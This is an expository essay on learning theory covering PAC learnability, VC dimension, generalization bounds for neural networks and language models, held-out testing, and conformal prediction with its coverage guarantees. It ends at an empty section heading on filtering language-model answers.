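PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a notion the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in a 1984 paper. The VC dimension determines which classes are PAC learnable. Classifiers that put a threshold on a line have VC dimension 1, because they can label a single point either way, but no threshold can label the left of two points 1 and the right point 0. The number of adjustable parameters is not a reliable substitute for the VC dimension. As Sterkenburg notes, the sine curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter, but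 their VC dimension is infinite.

A finite VC dimension suffices because it limits how many different labellings the class can produce. Thresholds, for example, can label 100 points on a line in only 101 of the $2^{100}$ possible ways. For each labelling, the chance that its error on the sample is misleading falls exponentially with the sample size, while the number of labellings grows only polynomially. In a large sample, the training errors of all classifiers in the class are therefore probably close to their true errors simultaneously, so it is safe to pick the classifier with the fewest training mistakes, a procedure called empirical risk minimization. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for every $m$ there are $2m$ items that the class can label in every possible way, and the adversary from the no-free-lunch theorem can use them. The class of all classifiers on an infinite domain has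 infinite VC dimension, so no rule is a PAC learner for it.

The finite-sample analysis gives the cost of memorizing in advance. Return to a domain of a million items, with any fixed labels and any probabilities. An item with probability $p$ adds at most $p(1-p)^m$ to the expected error of Memorize. This is never more than $1/(em)$, where $e \approx 2.718$, so the total is at most

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{em}.$$

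The bound exceeds 100% until about 368,000 examples and reaches 1% at 36.8 million. For thresholds on a line, without noise, any rule that fits the training data has an expected error of at most $2/(m+1)$, which is 1% at 199 examples. Both rules are consistent on their domains, but the first bound takes about 185,000 times as many examples to reach 1%.

But bad rules can have a PAC guarantee too, because the guarantee is relative to the chosen class. The rule that labels everything 0 is a perfect PAC learner for the class that contains only that classifier. Its user would at least notice the high error. If 40% of the training examples have label 1, the training error is 40%, and by the same theory the true error is probably close to that. A richer class may contain a better classifier but needs more data, and for large neural networks the resulting bound on the true error often exceeds 100%.

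Structural risk minimization, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed in 1974, is a way to avoid committing to one class. The user lists classes $H_1, H_2, \dots$ with finite VC dimensions $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and gives them weights $w_1, w_2, \dots$ that add up to at most 1. The rule then picks the classifier that minimizes

$$\text{training error} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{d_n + \ln(1/w_n) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

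where $n$ is the index of a class that contains the classifier. If $H_n$ consists of the polynomials of degree $n$, the rule moves to a higher degree only when the improvement in fit outweighs the larger penalty.

Sterkenburg argues that this is a good bet even for someone who doesn't believe that the world is simple. He considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. By his formula, with $\delta = 0.05$, the error term is about 44% smaller than for empirical risk minimization on the largest class if the best classifier is already in class 25, and about 2% larger if it is only in class 100.

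Nonuniform learnability is a stricter requirement than consistency. Memorize fails it on an infinite domain, and Sterkenburg proves that plain empirical risk minimization always fails it for a class of infinite VC dimension. For every large enough sample size, he constructs a distribution in which a third of the labels are noise. Empirical risk minimization then fits some of the noise, and with probability above 1/45 its error is at least 1/48 higher than the competing classifier's.

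But any list of classes works, sensible or not, as long as the user fixes it before seeing the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David discuss a version that weights each classifier by the length of its description in some language. A given classifier may take 3 bits to describe in one language and 100,000 in another. Their bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the classifier's training error understates its true error by at most five percentage points after 1,338 examples if the user chose the first language, but only after about 20 million if the user chose the second. The theory gives no reason to prefer either language, much as convergence gave no reason to prefer any of Carnap's weights.

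### Learning curves for a fixed distribution

A PAC bound must hold even if an adversary picks a new distribution for each sample size. People who train classifiers usually have one source of data and plot the error as they collect more. Bousquet and colleagues cite experiments from the early 1990s in which these learning curves fell much faster than PAC theory predicts.

A class of two classifiers that disagree on a region of probability $p$ is enough to explain the gap. A learner that picks the wrong one until it sees an example from that region has expected error $p(1-p)^n$ after $n$ examples. For any fixed $p$, this error falls exponentially with $n$. But an adversary who can choose a different $p$ for each $n$ can set it near $1/n$, which gives a worst-case error of about $1/(en)$. At 1,000 examples, the worst case is 0.04%, while the error for $p = 0.1$ is below $10^{-46}$.

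Bousquet and colleagues therefore let the constants depend on the distribution. A class is universally learnable at rate $R$ if some rule has an expected error of at most $C\,R(cn)$ for every noise-free distribution in which the class contains classifiers of arbitrarily small error, where $C$ and $c$ may vary with the distribution. They prove that, apart from trivial cases, the best possible rate is always exponential ($e^{-n}$), linear ($1/n$) or arbitrarily slow.

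The rate depends on a game in which an adversary presents instances one by one and declares each of the learner's guesses wrong. The adversary must always leave some classifier in the class that fits all the labels so far. If the adversary has no strategy for continuing forever, the class is learnable at an exponential rate. If it has one, the rate is at best linear. The rate is arbitrarily slow if the adversary can also continue forever when it presents one instance, then two at once, then three, and so on, with every pattern of labels remaining possible.

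A sensible learning rule can lack a PAC guarantee, because some classes that are not PAC learnable are still easy to learn. In one example, a domain is divided into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … items, and each classifier assigns label 1 to some items in a single block and 0 to everything else. The class has infinite VC dimension because the blocks grow without bound. But a learner can answer 0 until it sees an item with label 1. That item reveals the block, which leaves only finitely many classifiers, and a finite class can be learned at an exponential rate.

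But bad rules can also have an exponential rate. Memorize has one on the million items, where its error was $e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}$, so $c$ is one millionth. A good learner delayed by $10^{10}$ examples, like rule $B$ in the first section, has one too, with an enormous $C$. The theory describes the shape of real learning curves better than PAC bounds do, but unlike them it doesn't provide the constants needed to calculate a sample size.

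This standard does separate rules that PAC theory treats almost alike. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) apply it to empirical risk minimization that breaks ties between equally good classifiers in the worst possible way. They find that, where the method learns at all, it does so at one of four rates: exponential, $1/n$, $\log(n)/n$ or arbitrarily slow. The rate is exponential only for finite classes, and arbitrarily slow exactly when the VC dimension is infinite.

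One example uses thresholds on the whole numbers, where a classifier outputs 1 for numbers at or above some $t$ and 0 below it. Suppose the true label is always 0. After seeing only zeros, empirical risk minimization may put the threshold just above the largest number so far, and it then errs whenever a larger number is drawn. If the numbers are widely spread, the chance of this on the next draw is about $1/(n+1)$ after $n$ draws. A learner that outputs 0 everywhere until it sees a 1 makes no errors in this case, and it can still learn exponentially fast for any other threshold.

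### Random forests

Leo Breiman introduced random forests in 2001, and they are still among the most popular methods for tabular data. A forest is a collection of decision trees, often several hundred, that vote on the label. The algorithm grows each tree from a random resample of the data. At each branch, it considers a few randomly chosen features and picks the split that best separates the labels.

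For years nobody knew whether Breiman's random forest was consistent. In 2008 Gérard Biau, Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi proved consistency for a simplified forest that chooses its cuts at random, without using the data. If only 2 of 100 features matter, an average of 98% of this forest's cuts are on irrelevant features, so it will usually need far more data than Breiman's to become as accurate.

They also described a distribution on which forests with label-guided cuts fail. The instances lie in three squares, each with probability one third. The middle square is a two-by-two checkerboard of zeros and ones, and the other two consist of infinitely many stripes. Any single horizontal or vertical cut through the checkerboard leaves equal shares of zeros and ones on both sides, so it appears useless, although two cuts together would separate the zeros from the ones. The striped squares always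 have another stripe to separate, so the algorithm never cuts the middle square. It misclassifies half of that square, for a total error of at least 1/6, even though an error of zero is possible.

Erwan Scornet, Biau and Jean-Philippe Vert proved in 2015 that Breiman's own algorithm is consistent for predicting a number, under conditions that include uniformly distributed features and a target that is a sum of functions of one feature each. The last condition excludes checkerboards and any other pattern in which the effect of one feature depends on another. People had already been using random forests for fourteen years and could check them on data held back from training. The coin-toss calculation in the previous section shows that 738 held-back cases are enough to estimate a finished forest's error to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, whether or not the algorithm that grew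 it is consistent.

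## Generalization bounds for neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Like the perceptron, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then passes a number based on this sum to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, and a large network has billions of them. A generalization bound is a finite-sample guarantee that a classifier's true error exceeds its error on the training examples by at most a stated amount. For thresholds on a line, a few hundred examples make this amount small. Neural networks often classify new cases very well, but the classical bounds on their error rates are above 100%.

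### Error rates above 100%

In the VC bound, the error term is $c\sqrt{(d + \ln(1/\delta))/m}$. Suppose the VC dimension $d$ is one million and $m$ is 60,000, the number of training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Even if $c$ is only 1, the error term is about 4.08, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 100 million images.

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound on a network's error vacuous if it is no lower than the error of guessing labels at random. With ten equally common digits, guessing has an error of 90%, so any bound of 90% or more is vacuous. A vacuous bound may still be correct, even for a network with very low error.

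A better constant would not fix this. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that networks which generalize well on natural data can also fit training data with random labels. Suppose a network fits random labels from ten classes with zero training error. Nobody can predict a fresh random label, so its true error is 90%. A bound that depends only on the type of network, the sample size and the training error must therefore be at least 90% for this network. It is the same for a network that fits the real labels, where it is vacuous. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) lists this experiment among the evidence against explanations based on uniform convergence. The VC bound rests on uniform convergence, which means that training error is close to true error for all networks of a given type at once.

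Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that uniform convergence can fail even when it is restricted to the networks that training is likely to produce on real data. In their example, each input has a weak signal that reveals the label, plus thousands of coordinates of random noise. The classifier is linear, and training amounts to adding up the examples, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. The signals reinforce each other, so the classifier is right on nearly all fresh inputs. But the sum also contains the noise of every training example.

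Reversing the noise in each training example while keeping the signal gives a new dataset that was exactly as likely as the old one. The classifier trained on the old dataset gets every example in the new one wrong, because the stored noise now counts against the correct label and outweighs the signal. So for almost any dataset, training on other data could well have produced a classifier with a true error near zero but an error of 100% on that dataset. A bound that covers all these classifiers simultaneously has to allow for a gap of nearly 100% between the two errors.

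Gastpar and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns a single linear unit, one kind of distribution and one training algorithm. According to *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), later work recovered uniform convergence in similar settings, but only by analysing a substitute for the trained classifier or by restricting the problem.

### Do smaller bounds go with smaller errors?

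A bound of 408% could still help someone choose between two networks if the network with the smaller bound usually had the smaller error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, using all 2,187 combinations of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. Including repetitions and a second dataset of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at the same low loss, so nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly and differed mainly in how well they generalized.

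For each network they calculated about 40 complexity measures, some taken from generalization bounds and others from earlier experiments. They scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A perfect measure scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

| Measure | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
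| Spectral bound | how far the layers can stretch an input | −0.54 |
| VC dimension | how many labellings the architecture can produce | −0.25 |
| Path norm | the combined weights along all paths through the network | 0.37 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | how easily small changes to the weights spoil the fit | 0.48 |
| Noisy oracle | the measured gap itself, plus random noise of about two points | 0.71 |

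Someone who used the spectral bound to choose the better of two networks would have been wrong about 77% of the time. The VC dimension was a poor predictor of generalization because deeper networks have a higher VC dimension but generalized better in this experiment.

Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure which captured depth perfectly but ranked networks of equal depth at random would score 0.36, almost as much as the path norm. They therefore also averaged the scores over comparisons in which only one setting changes. By this average, the depth-only measure drops to 0.11, while the path norm scores 0.31 and scaled sharpness 0.52.

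Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging because a theory that predicts well on average can be completely wrong in particular situations. They ran 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures. In each comparison the two networks differed in one setting, and they discarded pairs whose errors were too close to tell apart. For every measure, they found at least one change of setting where it predicted the wrong direction with every random seed. Most measures correctly predicted that more training data would help, but some bounds based on the size of the weights increased with more data in certain small networks.

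This is a harsh standard, since a measure fails if it does badly in a single setting, and some measures did well in 90% of settings. But a practitioner deciding whether to add a layer has one particular setting in mind, and changes in depth were among those whose effects the measures predicted worst.

Zhang and Louis found that some measures also change with things that hardly affect the error. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on pictures of clothing. With one common training algorithm the path norm started at around 100,000, and with another it was near 0.1, although the test errors barely differed. They consider the objection that the training algorithm influences how well a network generalizes, so a good measure should depend on it. They reply that a measure should change when the network's predictions change, but not when only the scale of its weights changes.

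### What no formula can estimate

Gastpar and colleagues asked whether a better formula could accurately estimate a trained classifier's true error from the classifier and its training set. They proved that if the VC dimension is $d$ and there are at most $d/2$ training examples, no formula using only these two inputs is accurate to within about 1/8 for all learning algorithms and distributions.

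The no-free-lunch theorem helps explain where such a number comes from. If coin tosses decide the labels of the items missing from the training set, the trained classifier's true error is typically about 1/4 or more. But those labels could also all happen to match the classifier's predictions, and then its true error is zero. The training set and the classifier are the same in both cases, so the formula returns the same estimate, which must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them. The theorem covers at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution under consideration, so the failure isn't confined to a few contrived cases.

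A formula that also takes the learning algorithm into account can estimate the error better, but mainly for algorithms that aren't useful. If an algorithm ignores its data and always returns the same classifier, its training error is an excellent estimate of its true error. Gastpar and colleagues prove a trade-off between how well an algorithm learns and how well its error can be estimated. One of their examples uses parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. If an algorithm can learn a suitable subset of these functions from few examples, no formula can estimate its error to within 1/4 for every distribution.

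Gastpar and colleagues accept that researchers disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover. They recommend looking for bounds that assume something about both the algorithm and the distribution.

### Paying for each bit

The previous section mentioned a bound that weights each classifier by the length of its description, and researchers have adapted this idea to neural networks. The description is a string of bits in a code fixed in advance, in which no string is the beginning of another. Allot a classifier with a string of $C$ bits the fraction $2^{-C}$ of the failure probability $\delta$. These fractions add up to at most 1. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each classifier with its own small share of $\delta$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier satisfies

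$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits to write down, and with 60,000 examples the penalty is about 1,360 percentage points. Compressing the network to 1,000 bits would reduce the penalty to 7.6 percentage points.

This bound separates learning from memorizing. There are $2^m$ ways to assign two labels to $m$ examples, so a classifier that fits random labels typically takes about $m$ bits to describe. The penalty is then about 59%, so the bound guarantees less than random guessing would achieve. A network that fits real labels gets a useful bound only if its description is much shorter than the list of labels.

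The bound also identifies the delayed rule $B$ from the first section as a bad rule. If $B$'s early output is a fixed classifier with a short code, the bound is close to the training error, which is high. The inequality holds for good and bad rules alike, but the value of its right-hand side distinguishes them.

PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extends the idea from single classifiers to probability distributions over classifiers. The user picks a prior distribution $P$ before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, $Q$. To classify an input, one draws a classifier from $Q$ and uses its label. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $Q$,

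$$\text{average true error} \le \text{average training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{m}/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, measures how far $Q$ has moved from $P$. If $Q$ always picks the same classifier and $P$ gives that classifier probability $2^{-C}$, the divergence is $C \ln 2$, the same penalty as before. A wider $Q$ can have a much smaller divergence. If a network still works after small changes to its weights, the weights don't need to be specified precisely. Sharpness, one of the better measures in the ranking tests, appears in PAC-Bayes bounds for the same reason.

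In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this theory to obtain non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They searched for a bell-shaped distribution over the weights that minimized the bound. Their guarantee covers a network whose weights are drawn at random from that distribution, not the fixed network that ordinary training produces.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used compression to prove generalization bounds in 2022 and extended the method to the pre-training of language models in 2024. They let training change the weights only in a few random directions, so that a short list of numbers determines the whole network. They then rounded those numbers to a few levels and proved the bound for the resulting compressed network.

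Zhang and Louis examined why the 2022 bounds are tight. The compressed networks made many mistakes on their training data, whereas modern networks usually make almost none. With more data, this training error rose towards the test error, while the divergence, the main part of the complexity penalty, stayed almost flat and hardly differed between easy and hard datasets. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bounds are tight mostly because of the compressed network's measured error, and so may explain little about why the original network generalizes.

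### The bounds of 2026

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss in bits is low when it gave the actual next token a high probability. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, guessing evenly among all tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) derives a bound from the number of internal features a model uses, in the tens of thousands, instead of its number of weights. The bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, which is barely non-vacuous, and the measured loss is 7.37 bits. A loss of 14.84 bits is like guessing among 29,000 equally likely tokens instead of 50,000, and the measured loss is like guessing among 165. With a calibration sample of 32,000 instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits and is vacuous.

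Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give bounds much closer to measured performance for a model with four billion weights. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, a publicly available language model, and improve it on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Because the original model is fixed in advance, the code only has to describe the changes to it. With their 456,285 mathematics questions, an 8,000-bit description of the changes puts the guaranteed accuracy about eight percentage points below the accuracy on those questions.

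The researchers first train a "teacher" without limiting its code length. They then train a "student" to imitate the teacher by changing the original model only through a small set of adjustable numbers, and round those numbers to five levels. The bound still holds because it depends on the final student and not on how it was found. In four domains, the student's guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy. The student keeps 84 to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, but the teacher, which is the better model, has no such guarantee.

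The proof also requires the code to be independent of the training questions, so the guarantee would not follow if the original model had seen some of them during pre-training.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, obtain bounds for networks that nobody has compressed or randomized. They train a second, simpler classifier that has a good bound of its own. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the simpler classifier is wrong too or the two disagree, so

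$$\text{error of the network} \le \text{error of the simpler classifier} + \text{rate of disagreement}.$$

Estimating the rate of disagreement requires fresh inputs but no labels. For an image network with a measured error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, the best bound obtained this way is 17.4%. An older bound based on the size of the weights gives $3.8 \times 10^{21}\%$ for the same network.

The best bound, 17.4%, came from an ordinary test on held-out examples. They trained the simpler classifier on a random part of the labelled data and tested it on the rest. Their PAC-Bayes version gave 28.1%. For this, they first trained a network on 60–70% of the training set and used the remaining data for the bound. The divergence was then only about 1.6 (2.3 bits). Nearly all the learning had happened before the remaining data were used, so those data also worked much like a test set. In the compression version,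 which gave 35.1%, the best bound was for a network that improved only marginally, if at all, after its initial training.

### Testing on fresh examples

The direct way to use held-out examples is to test the finished network on them, as with the random forest in the previous section. By Hoeffding's inequality, 10,000 fresh examples determine its error to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence, however many weights the network has. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a tighter bound when the error rate is low. If a network mislabels 584 of 10,000 fresh images, its true error is below about 6.4% with 99% confidence. Bazinet and colleagues obtained a bound of 17.4% at the same confidence level.

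The test distinguishes well between finished networks, including those trained with different learning rules. An engineer can use the same 10,000 examples to compare 1,000 networks, provided that none of those examples were used in training and all the networks were fixed before the test. Dividing the failure probability by 1,000 widens the margin only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. This calculation no longer applies if the engineer keeps adjusting networks in response to the results.

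A test also requires labelled examples that could have gone into training, and it comes too late to guide what to train. Dziugaite and colleagues add that it explains nothing, because its result depends on every detail of the trained weights and the data. Gastpar and colleagues call validation a measurement after the fact, and contrast it with a theory that would predict how learning algorithms behave under many conditions and help people design new ones. These are good reasons to keep working on bounds, but the ranking tests suggest that existing bounds are still poorly suited to these purposes.

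Both kinds of guarantee assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the examples used to compute them. If a network learns to read scans from one hospital and passes a test there, neither its generalization bound nor its test result covers a second hospital with different scanners. Retesting on scans from the second hospital is the easier remedy. Zhu and colleagues show that when labelled data from the new distribution played no part in choosing the model, the penalty for code length disappears and only a Hoeffding term remains. With 10,000 labelled scans from the second hospital, the margin is again 1.4 points.

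## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Testing a network on new scans gives a hospital an overall error rate, but a doctor looking at a single scan would rather know which diagnoses are still possible for that patient. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, outputs a set of labels instead of a single one and guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any sample size and any model, even a useless one, and has no unknown constants.

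### From scores to sets

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set of $n$ labelled examples that played no part in the training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe these steps:

1. Choose a score $s(x, y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits instance $x$ badly. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, this can be one minus the probability of $y$.
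2. Compute the score of the correct label for each calibration example.
3. Let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up and $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of misses.
4. For a new instance, output every label with a score of at most $q$.

With 1,000 calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 901st smallest score. If $q$ is 0.85, the set contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives four diagnoses probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, the doctor sees the first two.

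If no two scores are equal, the guarantee is

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\big[Y \in C(X)\big] \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where $X$ is the new instance, $Y$ its correct label and $C(X)$ the set. The proof assumes only that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent examples from one distribution are exchangeable. The score of the new correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all $n+1$ scores. The set contains the correct label exactly when this rank is at most $k$, which has probability $k/(n+1)$. In the example that is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. With only eight calibration examples $k$ would be 9, and since there is no ninth score, the set has to contain every label.

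The 90% is an average over calibration sets, but a hospital uses only one. Coverage, the share of future cases whose prediction set contains the correct label, varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution. With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points, so coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and it is below 90% for nearly half of calibration sets. With 100 examples, the standard deviation is about 3 points.

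### Ninety labels out of a hundred

Suppose a classifier for 100 labels has learned nothing and gives every label a random score between 0 and 1. The 901st smallest of 1,000 such scores is about 0.9. Each label of a new instance, including the correct one, has a 90% chance of scoring below that. So the prediction sets contain about 90 labels each and cover the correct label 90% of the time, as the theorem guarantees.

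The same happens with numerical predictions, where a common score is the distance between the prediction and the true value. The delayed rule $B$ from the first section outputs 42 for the first $10^{10}$ observations. If it is used to predict the heights of adults in centimetres, and heights follow a normal distribution with mean 170 and standard deviation 10, conformal prediction turns its output into an interval from about −99 to 183 cm, which covers 90% of adults. For a model that always predicts 170, the interval runs from about 154 to 186 cm and also covers 90% of adults.

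The theorem doesn't limit the size of the sets, so a bad model shows up in their size. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score "the single most important decision when implementing conformal prediction", because a poor score leads to overly large sets. A user can measure the average size on fresh cases without needing their labels.

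A smaller average size is not always better, though. Angelopoulos and Bates report that the simple score in step 1 gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often.

### Coverage for each patient

The guarantee concerns marginal coverage, an average over all cases. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always cover people in group A and never cover anyone in group B have 90% marginal coverage. Patients would prefer conditional coverage, which requires

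$$P\big[Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\big] \ge 1-\alpha$$

for practically every possible description $x$ of a patient.

No useful method can guarantee conditional coverage for all distributions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates a theorem about numerical predictions by Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman. If the features are continuous, any method with guaranteed conditional coverage produces intervals of infinite expected length for almost every patient, because the data never include a second patient with exactly the same features. Without an assumption that similar patients have similar outcomes, nobody can rule out that this patient's outcome is completely different from theirs.

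But a useless method can have conditional coverage. It ignores the patient and the data, and outputs all real numbers with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise, so its coverage is exactly 90% for every patient under every distribution. A test that requires distribution-free conditional coverage would therefore accept this useless method and reject every method whose intervals have finite expected length.

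Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, for example 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to raise marginal coverage to 99.5%. Even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of its members. They prove that no method can do essentially better on expected length. For normally distributed errors, a 99.5% interval is only about 43% wider than a 95% one, but the increase is larger when the errors have heavier tails or the subgroups are smaller.

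Coverage is much easier to guarantee for groups that the user names in advance. If each group has its own threshold $q$, the ordinary guarantee holds within each group, provided that the calibration set has enough members of every group. The random classifier also achieves this coverage, because its scores don't depend on the patient.

### When the data change

The proof fails if new cases differ systematically from the calibration examples. If someone uses the interval from 154 to 186 cm for a volleyball club whose members average 185 cm, with the same standard deviation, coverage drops from 90% to about 56%. Statisticians can correct for some changes by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new cases. This works only if they know how much more common each kind of case has become and the relation between features and labels has stayed the same.

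Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, propose a method that assumes nothing about the data. It applies when cases arrive one by one and the correct answer becomes known after each prediction. At time $t$ the method builds a set with a nominal miss rate $\alpha_t$, then updates

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a step size. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next set, while a hit narrows it slightly. At a 90% target, nine hits exactly cancel out one miss.

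The proof takes a few lines. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method outputs everything, cannot miss, and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If $\alpha_t$ exceeds 1, the method outputs the empty set, misses, and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates shows that the total of $\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t$ is the overall change in $\alpha_t$ divided by $\gamma$, so

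$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This holds for every sequence, including one that an adversary chooses. Gibbs and Candès use $\gamma = 0.005$. With that value and $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, the bound is $181/T$, which falls to one percentage point after 18,100 observations, or about 72 years of trading days.

In their experiments, the method did far better than the bound guarantees. They predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and tracked coverage over 500-day windows. For the four stocks they show in detail, coverage stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. They chose these four because a version with constant $\alpha_t$ clearly failed on them. For example, it often missed the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

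### Everything for nine days, then nothing

A rule that ignores the data also meets this guarantee. It outputs all possible values for nine days and the empty set on the tenth, then repeats, so it misses exactly one day in ten on every sequence. Its count of misses is never more than 0.9 away from the target, so after $T$ days its miss rate is within $0.9/T$ of the target. This bound is about 200 times smaller than the adaptive method's bound of $181/T$. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses a rule of this kind as a baseline and describes its sets as "practically useless".

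Researchers have proposed several stricter criteria that exclude the nine-day rule. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses regret, which is a rule's total loss minus that of the best fixed radius. Let $S_t$ be the smallest radius with which an interval around the prediction on day $t$ would have covered the true value. At a 90% target, a rule's loss is 0.9 for each unit by which its radius was too small, or 0.1 for each unit by which it was too large. Suppose $S_t$ is always 1 and the largest allowed radius is 10. The best fixed radius is then 1, with zero loss. The nine-day rule has a loss of $0.1 \times 9 = 0.9$ on each of the nine days with radius 10, and also 0.9 on the tenth with radius 0. Its regret therefore grows by 0.9 a day, whereas good methods have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ days.

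Low regret can't replace coverage, however, because in the same example a radius of 0.999 incurs almost no loss but never covers the true value. A single best radius is also a poor benchmark if conditions change, so Bhatnagar and colleagues require low regret within every stretch of time as well as overall.

*Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses another criterion, which requires coverage near the target within each group of cases that received the same threshold. The nine-day rule fails this criterion because it covers 100% of cases with one of its thresholds and 0% with the other.

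*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) measures the gap between 90% and each day's probability of coverage, given the past, and adds up these gaps. The nine-day rule has a gap of 10 points on nine days and 90 points on the tenth, an average of 18, although its average coverage is exactly 90%. For independent data whose distribution changes abruptly $N$ times over $T$ days, the paper gives an algorithm with a total gap of order $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and proves that no algorithm can do better.

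All three criteria assess how a rule sets its threshold, not the quality of the scores. On stable data, a rule that finds the 90% threshold for random scores meets all three, even though its prediction sets contain about 90 out of 100 possible labels.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) includes size in the guarantee. The rule outputs intervals between 0 and 1, and their average length must be close to that of the best fixed interval in hindsight. For exchangeable data, one algorithm matches that length with a coverage shortfall that tends to zero. On arbitrary sequences, any rule that keeps its intervals within a constant factor of the best length must sometimes miss several times as often as the target allows. That multiple grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the longest and shortest lengths considered. If the points to cover are a model's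 errors, the best fixed length still depends on the model, and it is long for a poor model because the errors are widely scattered.

Making the long-run guarantee tighter can also make a rule worse. An oracle that knows the distribution and covers with probability exactly 90% every day would have a standard deviation of 30 in its number of misses over 10,000 independent days, so it lacks the nine-day rule's guarantee of $0.9/T$. A rule that must keep its count of misses closer to the target than the oracle does has to compensate by widening its sets after chance misses and narrowing them after chance hits.

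*The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) calculates how much a long-run guarantee can worsen daily coverage on stable data. The guarantee requires the long-run miss rate to stay within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every sequence. If $\beta$ is at most 1/2, a rule can meet this requirement and still keep its daily coverage as close to 90% on stable data as split conformal prediction does, up to a constant factor. If $\beta$ is larger, the sum of the daily gaps from 90% must grow at least like $T^{\beta}$ for some distributions. The adaptive method with a fixed step has $\beta = 1$, and its daily coverage keeps fluctuating even on stable data.

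### Filtering the answers of language models

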